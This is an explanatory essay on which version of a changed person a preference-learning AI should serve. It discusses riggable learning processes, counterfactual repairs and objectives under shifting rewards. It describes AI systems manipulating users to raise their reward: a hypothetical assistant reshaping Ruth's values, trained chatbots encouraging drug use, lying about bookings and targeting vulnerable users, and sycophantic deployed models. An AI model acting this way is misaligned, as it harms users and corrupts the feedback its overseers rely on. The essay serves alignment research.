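# Specifying which human a preference learner must serve when the human can be altered

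## The problem: serving a person who may change

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from behaviour, statements or feedback, and acts on what it infers. Examples include recommendation feeds and chatbots trained on people's ratings. The person whose preferences the learner should serve is its principal. Reading, illness, medicine and age can all change a principal, and so can spending hours a day with the learner itself. An alteration is any change in a principal's values, beliefs, memory or abilities, whatever its cause. After a large enough alteration, the learner may take orders from someone who has the principal's name and bank account but wants things the principal would once have refused.

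Philosophers, doctors and judges have long argued over whether to follow a person's wishes from before or after a change, mostly in cases of dementia and old promises. Writing a rule for a machine to follow is a newer problem, and it is harder in one respect because the machine may have changed the person.

### How a learner works out what someone wants

In a hypothetical example, Ruth appoints a learning assistant to manage her savings and tells it to give a tenth of her income to charity. Her instruction leaves out details such as which charities to support, whether to calculate the tenth before or after tax, and what to do in a bad year. The assistant fills these gaps by making proposals and recording which ones she approves. It uses that record to estimate a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes or courses of events that Ruth wants more. It then looks for the way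 of acting with the highest expected total reward.

Engineers have two main methods for learning what a person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches what a person does and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the task as judging which of two responses to the same prompt better fits human objectives. Developers collect many such judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and train the system to score well on that model.

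Both methods need some account of how wants produce choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common one is Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected worth to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and in the limit of large β she always chooses the best. With two options, the odds of giving against keeping are exp(β[U(give) − U(keep)]). So if Ruth approves nine donations in ten, the odds are nine to one, and β times the gap in worth is ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of giving.

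U does not depend on time in that formula, so every choice Ruth makes is evidence about the same function. Much of the assumption's appeal is that a learner can pool years of data and has a definite target. But suppose Ruth approves 90 donations out of 100 in her first year and 10 out of 100 in her second. The pooled total is 100 out of 200, so the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. The learner infers that Ruth either is indifferent to giving or chooses at random, although she was not indifferent in either year. It puts the chance that she approves the next donation at 50 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

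In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) find that otherwise very different methods share the premise of "a single objective whose authority does not change over time". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same diagnosis in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and replace the single objective with a changing family of reward functions.

The assumption is often good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it reasonable for a system that serves its users briefly and on narrow tasks. Some preferences are also surprisingly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people the instructions they had written for an ideal AI model about 22 months earlier. Of 530 participants, 488 (92 per cent) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented what they wanted. This figure probably overstates stability, since it is easy to agree with one's own words.

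Choices look less stable when people repeat them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and included the same six pairs twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, changed their answer to an identical pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so most often when the considerations on each side were most mixed. Some of these changes surely came from tiredness or inattention, and a learner should ignore those, but it should follow any that came from people thinking harder and reaching a better view, as some may have. A learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from the choices alone, which Keswani and colleagues consider a basic defect of learning from choices.

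Over a lifetime the changes are larger and have many causes. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, that older adults turn towards close relationships, that hunger and scarcity make people more inclined to seek immediate relief, and that choosing something can itself make people value it more.

One way to keep a fixed target is to assume that people change only because they learn about the world or about their own tastes. A stable set of wants then lies underneath, and the learner can aim at what the person would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial answer, but it fails when people come to value different things without having learned any fact that makes the new values better informed than the old, as some do. In such a case, no single set of informed wants underlies both Ruth's old wants and her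 new ones, so someone has to decide which the learner should act on.

### Four ways Ruth might change

Suppose that several years later Ruth tells the assistant to stop the donations. She uses the same words in all four versions of the story.

**Case A.** Ruth has spent a year reading about charity and arguing with friends. She now thinks she owes more to her family than to strangers, and she can explain why.

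**Case B.** Ruth has developed dementia. She does not remember giving the original instruction, and she is confused and upset when she notices the monthly payment.

**Case C.** Ruth's doctors treat her Parkinson's disease with electrical brain stimulation, which also lifts her mood. She wants to spend freely, including the charity's tenth, and says she feels better than she has in years.

In Case D, the assistant has shifted Ruth's tastes in small daily steps towards ones that are easy to satisfy. Its score depends on how satisfied she is. Donations lead to questions, second thoughts and the occasional complaint, but Ruth is very easy to please if she only wants to see her balance rise. None of the assistant's messages was a lie, or even especially pushy.

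Case D is the least familiar of the four, but researchers have measured its components. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who talked with a language model moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to a control group, mainly by putting more weight on self-enhancement. The shift had almost vanished by the next task. People's opinions of the model did not predict whether they had moved, which gives less reason to expect that Ruth would notice.

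Longer exposure may have a larger lasting effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people through a month of daily AI use. The share who would rather take a personal matter to a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent, and among participants assigned to personal conversations it fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. The effects are modest, and neither experiment shows a system steering people towards whatever raises its own score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of that further step, which it calls "preference laundering". Over a long interaction, the system's objectives become the user's own wishes, which the system can then genuinely serve.

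### Is she still Ruth?

People who ask whether someone with dementia, or a friend after a religious conversion, is still the same person may be asking any of three things. They may want to know whether the person is numerically the same individual (one being, not two), whether her instructions should still bind those who act for her, or whether they should still look after her. The subject here is the second question, the principal's authority, which needs to be separated from the other two.

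Everyday language is a poor guide to numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that someone who loses her memory or changes greatly in character may no longer be "the same person" in the ordinary sense, but that saying so presupposes she was there before the change. She is the same individual, though a different sort of person. By that standard, Ruth is the same individual in all four cases. A philosopher who ties our existence to memory and character could dispute this for very late dementia, but hardly for the other three cases.

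Establishing whether someone is still the same person does not settle whether their earlier or later preferences should have authority, as two examples show. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), a man vows at twenty never to pass up a juicy steak and later becomes a vegetarian. Nobody thinks he has to eat the steak. In the bioethics chapter *Personal Identity Theory*, a sixty-year-old woman called Mary signs a document refusing life-extending treatment, including antibiotics, if she can ever neither carry out any of the activities of daily living nor recognise the people she loves. At seventy-five she has reached that state, seems contented in it, and catches pneumonia.

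The chapter treats as plausible both the view that a person is a living human animal and the view that a person is a being with the capacity for consciousness. On either account of numerical identity, the woman in the nursing home is the woman who signed the document. The chapter concludes that the document keeps its presumptive authority, and that any serious reason to doubt that authority must rest on something other than numerical identity.

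So the steak-eater and Mary each remain the same person, but his earlier wish lapses while hers stands. Readers who would give Mary the antibiotics can reject the verdict that her earlier wish stands without denying that she is still Mary. Authority can also belong to someone else. A competent adult may name a proxy to make medical decisions for her, and this does not make the proxy the patient.

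Looking after someone is also different from following their wishes. Mary seems to enjoy being dressed, fed and spoken to, and nurses who follow her document exactly still owe her comfort and company. In case B, the assistant might be right to stop taking Ruth's instructions about her savings, but it would still have to keep her heating on. Conversely, executors carry out the wishes of the dead, whom nobody can make better or worse off in any ordinary sense.

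One example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) leaves almost nothing in dispute except authority. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He is still her husband, and she is free to nurse him through any illness, but she must decide whether his request releases her from the promise.

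Parfit grants that most people believe someone of sound mind can always release another person from a commitment made to him. He gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, which the troops should obey. To refuse a clear-headed husband, the wife has to think that she made her promise, in some sense, to another man, the earlier self whom he has replaced. Parfit finds it natural for her to think this.

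Ruth's assistant is in roughly the same position as the wife, except that somebody has to write down in advance how the assistant will decide, and it has been able to influence Ruth every day for years.

### The form of a principal criterion

A principal criterion is a rule that says whether, or how far, a changed person still counts as the principal. It has the form of a function:

C(p₀, pₜ, h) → {no, yes}, or a number from 0 to 1

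Here p₀ is the person who appointed the learner, pₜ is the person giving instructions now, and h is the history between them. For Ruth, p₀ and pₜ would describe her values, beliefs, memory and abilities at the two times, and h would contain the books, the diagnoses, the electrode settings and every message the assistant sent.

Many rules that people find natural use only part of this information. "Obey whoever holds the account today" ignores p₀ and h. A rule based on how much Ruth now resembles her earlier self uses p₀ and pₜ but not h. Suppose cases A and D end with exactly the same Ruth, who holds the same opinions, remembers equally well and gives the same reasons. A function of p₀ and pₜ alone must then return the same verdict on both, because its inputs are the same. Anyone who thinks the assistant should obey Ruth in A but not in D needs a rule that also uses the history, h.

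The version that returns a number also needs an interpretation. The number could be a weight w, with the learner maximising w·Rₜ + (1 − w)·R₀, a blend of the present and original reward functions. Suppose the original Ruth values the donation at +10 and the present Ruth at −5. With w = 0.6, the blend is +1 and the assistant makes the donation. With w = 0.7, it is −0.5 and the donations stop. A small error in w can therefore reverse the decision, and the sum makes sense only if both reward functions share a common scale, which nothing in the data guarantees. Alternatively, the number could determine the scope of Ruth's authority, so that the assistant might have to follow her instructions on the weekly shopping but not on the sale of her house.

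If the answer is no, the present Ruth's instruction does not bind the assistant by itself. That still leaves open whether the assistant should go back to the old instruction, turn to someone Ruth named, or leave the money alone. A bad fallback can harm her even if the criterion is sensible.

### Three demands

**The rule can be written down formally.** It has to use quantities that a learner could at least estimate from records. "Of sound mind" and "really her" don't meet this requirement as they stand, though they may work well for a wife or a judge who can look at the whole case. Parfit says that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self has begun, and that speakers may choose when to talk of one. He can accept this because insincere uses tend to be obvious to other people, but a program needs a definite threshold. The program also never observes p₀ directly, only what Ruth said and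 did in the early days, so a usable rule has to work with an imprecise estimate of the person it starts from.

**The learner cannot profit by exploiting it.** In case D the learner profits by making a new Ruth who is easier to please and whom the rule accepts as principal. A less obvious way to cheat is to get the real Ruth disqualified. If the rule withdraws authority from anyone who seems confused, an assistant with a sharp and critical client gains whenever she seems confused, and a few badly laid-out statements might be enough to make her seem so. A criterion therefore has to work even when the learner can influence pₜ, h, and the evidence about both. A learning process whose expected result depends on how the learner acts is called riggable.

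**It does not cause lock-in.** Lock-in means holding a person to preferences they have since had good reason to give up. The vegetarian bound to his steak is one example. In case A, lock-in would mean that Ruth reads for a year, changes her mind for reasons she can explain, and finds that her money is still used according to the instructions she gave before she did the reading.

Some of these demands are easy to meet if we give up on the others. A rule that always treats the present person as the principal is simple and locks nobody into their earlier values, but in case D it lets the assistant benefit from creating a more easily pleased principal. We could prevent this with a nearly as simple rule that never accepts the changed person as the principal after any change of values, but that rule fails Ruth completely in case A.

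Of the four cases, A and D are the closest to settled. Ruth should get her way in A, and in D the assistant should gain nothing from what it did to her, so a criterion that gets either one wrong has a serious flaw. In B and C, thoughtful people disagree about whether a contented woman with dementia may overrule her earlier self, and about whether the Ruth with the electrodes is disinhibited or has simply stopped being miserable. A criterion could give either answer in B or C and still be credible, provided that it bases the answer on something the assistant can measure and cannot manufacture.

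## Testing whether the learner can gain by changing the person

To check whether a rule lets Ruth's assistant gain by changing her, we need a definition of gain that does not depend on calling any one message manipulative. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give one in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study a learner that pursues its reward function while still learning it, so the learner can affect the same answers it uses as evidence about the goal.

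### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

The learner takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record of both is a history, h, and the learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The learner acts in an environment, μ, which in Ruth's case would include her tastes, her friends and the way she reacts to messages. The learner does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability.

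Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process ρ as a probability distribution over reward functions for each complete history:

P(R | h, ρ)

If Ruth approves nine donations in ten over a year, for example, ρ might assign 95 per cent probability to a reward function that favours giving. The definition does not require the process to be sensible. "Believe whatever Ruth said last" is a learning process, and so is "believe whatever is in the settings file", even if the assistant can edit the file.

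For each history, the expected reward function is the sum of the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability. Before acting, the learner can calculate the average of this function under any policy it might follow. The learning process is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history, and riggable otherwise. The learner can still learn a great deal from an unriggable process. Its probability for a reward function may go from 50 per cent to certainty, as long as the learner cannot choose the direction of the change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called an earlier version of this condition "conservation of expected ethics".

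An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fixed rule η gives the probability of each reward function from the environment alone, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The learner's actions can change only the last factor, its belief about the environment, and no planned investigation can raise a belief on average. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Ruth likes giving may revise that to 20 or 95 per cent after asking her, but the possible revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70 per cent. The expected reward function is therefore the same under every policy.

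### Asking a parent about a career

In the paper's running example, a child cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, because banking is the easier goal. Whether the child can rig this process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose the parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the right career is already a fact about the family and either parent will reveal it.

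Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Choosing which parent to ask then amounts to choosing a career, so the process is riggable. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because doing so brings 9 and asking the father would bring 1. Yet asking her is the worse choice under either reward function taken on its own. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal learner to accept a certain loss under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions does lead an optimal learner to accept such a loss.

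The last possibility is that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The process is then unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, but it is still influenceable. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. Any prior fact that settled the matter would have to favour both careers in the same family, so no such fact can exist.

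Unriggable processes are therefore not always uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If we may enlarge the set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart can look odd. For the four families, it assigns half the banker function plus half the doctor function where the parents disagree, and one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function where both say "banker". When the mother says "banker", those two kinds of family are equally likely, so their reward functions average to the banker function.

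### Why even odds are not enough

A learner can abuse a process without changing the expected reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides which side it plays in chess. On heads, it plays White and is rewarded if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and is rewarded if White does not win. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the learner swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But if the learner swaps them, it can earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is far easier than winning.

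Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015, using a learner that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It will soon find out which option is easy, meaning it can produce three, and which is hard, meaning it can produce only one. If it stays unsure, it produces three of the easy option and expects a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks a reliable source who will tell it that the hard option is right, it expects only 1, so it does not ask. Its probabilities for cake and death average one half whether or not it asks. Armstrong proposed requiring that these expected probabilities stay fixed given any fact, including which option is easy.

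### The counterfactual repair

The 2020 paper gives a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable and illustrates it with an envelope. If we tell a learner to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect the target. If we tell it to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward function itself. We could instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched it on. The learner can still put its own reward function in the envelope, but that is not evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

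In general, the designer picks a default policy, π₀, works out which histories it would produce in each environment, and applies the original learning process to those:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side does not include the learner's actual actions. However, someone has to choose π₀, and the learner needs a model of the world that determines what would have happened under π₀.

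Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the learner and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An ordinary learner adopts the first answer it hears, and if it asks nobody, its goal stays half banker and half doctor. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to walk east, so its goal is whatever the mother would say. The paper scores both learners by that goal, which it treats as the correct one.

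| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

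In the first row, the process is riggable, and the ordinary learner asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows. Its goal can change only after it hears her answer, so it makes a round trip that takes five turns. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money without asking.

The second row is worse. The learner avoids asking either parent because it knows that both would say "doctor". Until it asks, half of its goal is still banking, so the money counts for 5. Under the correct goal, it has achieved nothing and used up a turn.

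The third process is unriggable but influenceable. The learner asks the father because he is nearer, and does the wrong thing whenever the mother would have disagreed. The 2.45 it earns depends on treating the mother as right. If the default policy were to walk west, the father's answer would be correct and the same behaviour would earn the full 5.2. The repair lets whoever writes the default policy, rather than the learner, choose which parent to treat as right.

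### Applying the test to Ruth

Armstrong and colleagues write about reward functions and do not discuss whether a changed person keeps her authority, so this section extends their test to that question. A principal criterion and its fallback together work as a learning process, because they determine from a given history whose wants the assistant pursues. The criterion is riggable if the learner's policy changes who is expected to count as principal. Here "who" has to mean the person with the values she holds at that point. If only the name mattered, the rule "obey whoever holds the account" would pass the test trivially, because it picks out Ruth under every policy.

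Suppose the assistant can score 5 by serving Ruth as she was when she appointed it, and 9 by serving a Ruth who only wants to see her balance rise. Left alone, she has a 10 per cent chance of drifting that way. With daily nudges, the chance is 60 per cent. If the present Ruth is always the principal, the two policies are worth:

Leave her alone: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4

Nudge her: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4

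The rule is riggable, and the assistant gains 2 points by rigging it. If only the original Ruth counts, the assistant scores 5 under both policies and gains nothing from the nudges. Even this rule is safe only if it refers to what she actually wanted, not to what the files now show. An assistant that can choose which of her old messages to keep can still influence what the files show.

The assistant could get Ruth disqualified as confused by steering the answer in the ways Armstrong's 2015 paper lists: choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words, and asking leading questions. An assistant might also be able to choose between two doctors who are equally likely to pass her but sometimes disagree. If it must choose before learning anything about their opinions, it cannot shift the odds, and the process is unriggable. But its choice still decides the result whenever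 the doctors disagree, as in the third row of the table.

The counterfactual repair would make the principal the Ruth who would have existed without the assistant. This works well in case D, because it removes the effect of the nudges. In case A it works only if she would have done her reading anyway. If the assistant recommended the first book, the counterfactual Ruth never opened it, and the donations continue against the real Ruth's considered judgement, which is lock-in. The repair also does little for cases B and C, since Ruth would have developed dementia or Parkinson's disease with or without an assistant, and someone still has to decide whether the ill or treated Ruth has authority. The counterfactual Ruth's wishes also become harder to infer as the years pass and the two lives diverge.

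Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can affect what the humans do. Avoiding this requires defining many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". For Ruth, a court order, a relative's objection or her own second thoughts about the rule would be modifications of this kind. If nobody can make them, any mistake in the original rule will remain for as long as the assistant is in use.

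A usable criterion will therefore probably be riggable to some degree. The paper allows for compromises that are "almost unriggable". We can compare criteria by how much the learner gains by rigging, which was 2 points in the example, and by how easily someone else could notice the rigging.

### What trained systems learn to do

The calculations so far assume a learner that finds the best available policy. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds policies that work by influencing people. This involves testing both whether a system tries to influence people and whether people change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures these separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India.

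Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training can make a learner try to gain by changing the person, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, starting from about 128,000 opening situations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling customers that a failed booking had gone through.

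The setting closest to case D involved users wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it in the short run and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic as a description of all users.

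But a model may learn harmful behaviour even when only a few users are susceptible to it. When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking.

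Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to add much harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training leads models to exploit people as they are, but weaker evidence that it leads models to change people over months.

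Simulated users also imperfectly represent real people. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o simulated each participant. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Without knowing which model was which, the real participants preferred the two models fine-tuned on human ratings, which had become more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The experiment did not measure how such models affect people over time.

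The same thing happened in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and this and other changes probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it, then began withdrawing the update three days later. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences.

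*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to come back. A learner rewarded for return visits would therefore have an incentive to change people in this way, although the experiment did not train such a learner.

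Training models directly to influence people also works. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) found a similar trade-off when they optimised models for the approval of simulated audiences. A 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, and such behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

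Changing someone's opinion on one issue is still very different from changing what they value. The shift towards personal focus in *Deflecting the Value Compass* is closer to a change in values, but it arose under instructions not to advocate any. It therefore shows that conversation can change people's priorities, but not that training rewards such changes. The same paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to shift moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

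*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of real use, in which language models classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of them. In 0.048 per cent, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. The potential for distorting someone's view of reality was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

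Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted value judgements that were not their own. But their method could hardly have detected one, because they examined only single conversations and relied on the user expressing regret before the conversation ended.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of regret. Users who had acted against their values gave much less approval than average, often because they had noticed and regretted it. Ratings like these would penalise an assistant for influence that its user recognises and regrets, but in case D, Ruth recognises nothing and is more satisfied than before.

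## Choosing which moment's preferences count

In case D, the assistant benefits because Ruth judges its work by preferences it has helped shape. A natural remedy is to settle which moment's preferences count: the day she appointed it, the day of each decision, or some later day when she can look back. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model and used it to compare eight such choices. Each one either rewards influence that people may not want or leaves the learner able to do very little.

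### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a learner's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the learner, the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The extended version is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ consists of her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates the learner's actions. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, because a single action may both move Ruth's money and change how she feels about moving it. Each cognitive state θ has its own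 reward function, R_θ.

Any version of Ruth can therefore score any step, even one that happens when she is in a different state. The score Ruth gives today to a payment made during her future dementia is separate from the score she will give it at the time.

Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer from the person in state θ. By this definition, Ruth's improved mood in case C gives her a new reward function even if her underlying values are the same. Carroll and colleagues would rather exclude some temporary states, such as no longer wanting breakfast after eating it, but they doubt any method will cleanly separate preferences from moods, beliefs and biases.

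If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the learner can follow it. If no such policy exists, the situation is normatively ambiguous. All four of Ruth's cases are ambiguous because one version of Ruth wants the donations to continue and another wants them to stop.

Defining influence also requires a baseline. This baseline is the natural reward evolution, the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states the person would go through if the learner always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution, even by accident. Ruth's dementia is part of her natural reward evolution, but the assistant's nudges are not. The definition assumes that some action counts as doing nothing, which is awkward for a feed that has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary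 news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state, or stays in it. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
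|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist he can become each have a preference about what Bob sees at all times, including the times when he is the other one. Natural Bob never wants to see this material and the conspiracy theorist always does, so no policy is best for both.

Suppose the system lets Bob score each step as he is when the step begins, and adds up the scores. Over one step, doing nothing scores 10 and showing the material scores −100. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20. Showing the material scores −100 in the first step, but a converted Bob then gives the second step 100, so the total is 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and converting him scores 100, so under this rule the system should convert him. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H and converting him scores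 100(H − 2), which is larger whenever H is 3 or more.

A score of −100 may understate how much natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he reported −1,000 instead, converting him would be worthwhile only from the thirteenth step. But he would then be choosing his score to win the argument, and the converted Bob could do the same by reporting +1,000. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two would keep reporting more extreme scores indefinitely.

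They also prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average achievable without it, then changing the person is optimal over a long enough period. An initial loss of reward only makes that period longer. If converting Ruth lost her assistant 40 points through complaints and then brought 9 points a month instead of 5, the assistant would make up the loss after ten months.

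A shorter planning period would protect Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people distrust the system later, so it is the best choice for a system that plans one step ahead but a poor choice for one that plans further. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. But a longer period could also allow a system to learn that creating addictive habits in users brings even more reward.

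### Eight objectives

An objective must specify which cognitive state is used to score each step. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score a person in state θ gives step t, and θ₀, θₜ and θ_H are her states at the start, at step t and at the end. P₀ is a probability under the natural reward evolution. The learner maximises the expected value of the formula, except under ParetoUD, which sets conditions instead. The last column assumes Bob starts in his natural state.

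| Objective | Formula or condition | What the learner does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Converts him if it has three steps or more |
| Final | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | Converts him even if it has only one |
| Initial | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Leaves him alone |
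| Myopic | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Σₜ R(θ*, t) for a chosen state θ* | Depends on which Bob the designer chooses |
| ParetoUD | Every R_θ rates the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Leaves him alone |

**Real-time reward** rests on the idea that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this, because they add up clicks as people make them. Besides converting Bob, real-time reward can favor influence that every version of a person opposes. In another example, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns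 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the learner gains by moving her to the state in which she scores everything higher.

**Final reward** judges behaviour by the preferences a person ends up with, on the grounds that people's judgements usually improve with time. But the learner can change those preferences. With one step available, it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and collects a reward of 100 instead of the 10 it would get by leaving him as he was. The objective ignores that Bob originally didn't want to become one. The original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate a piece of behaviour after watching it. A learner can then gain by flattering them or hiding information from them before they rate.

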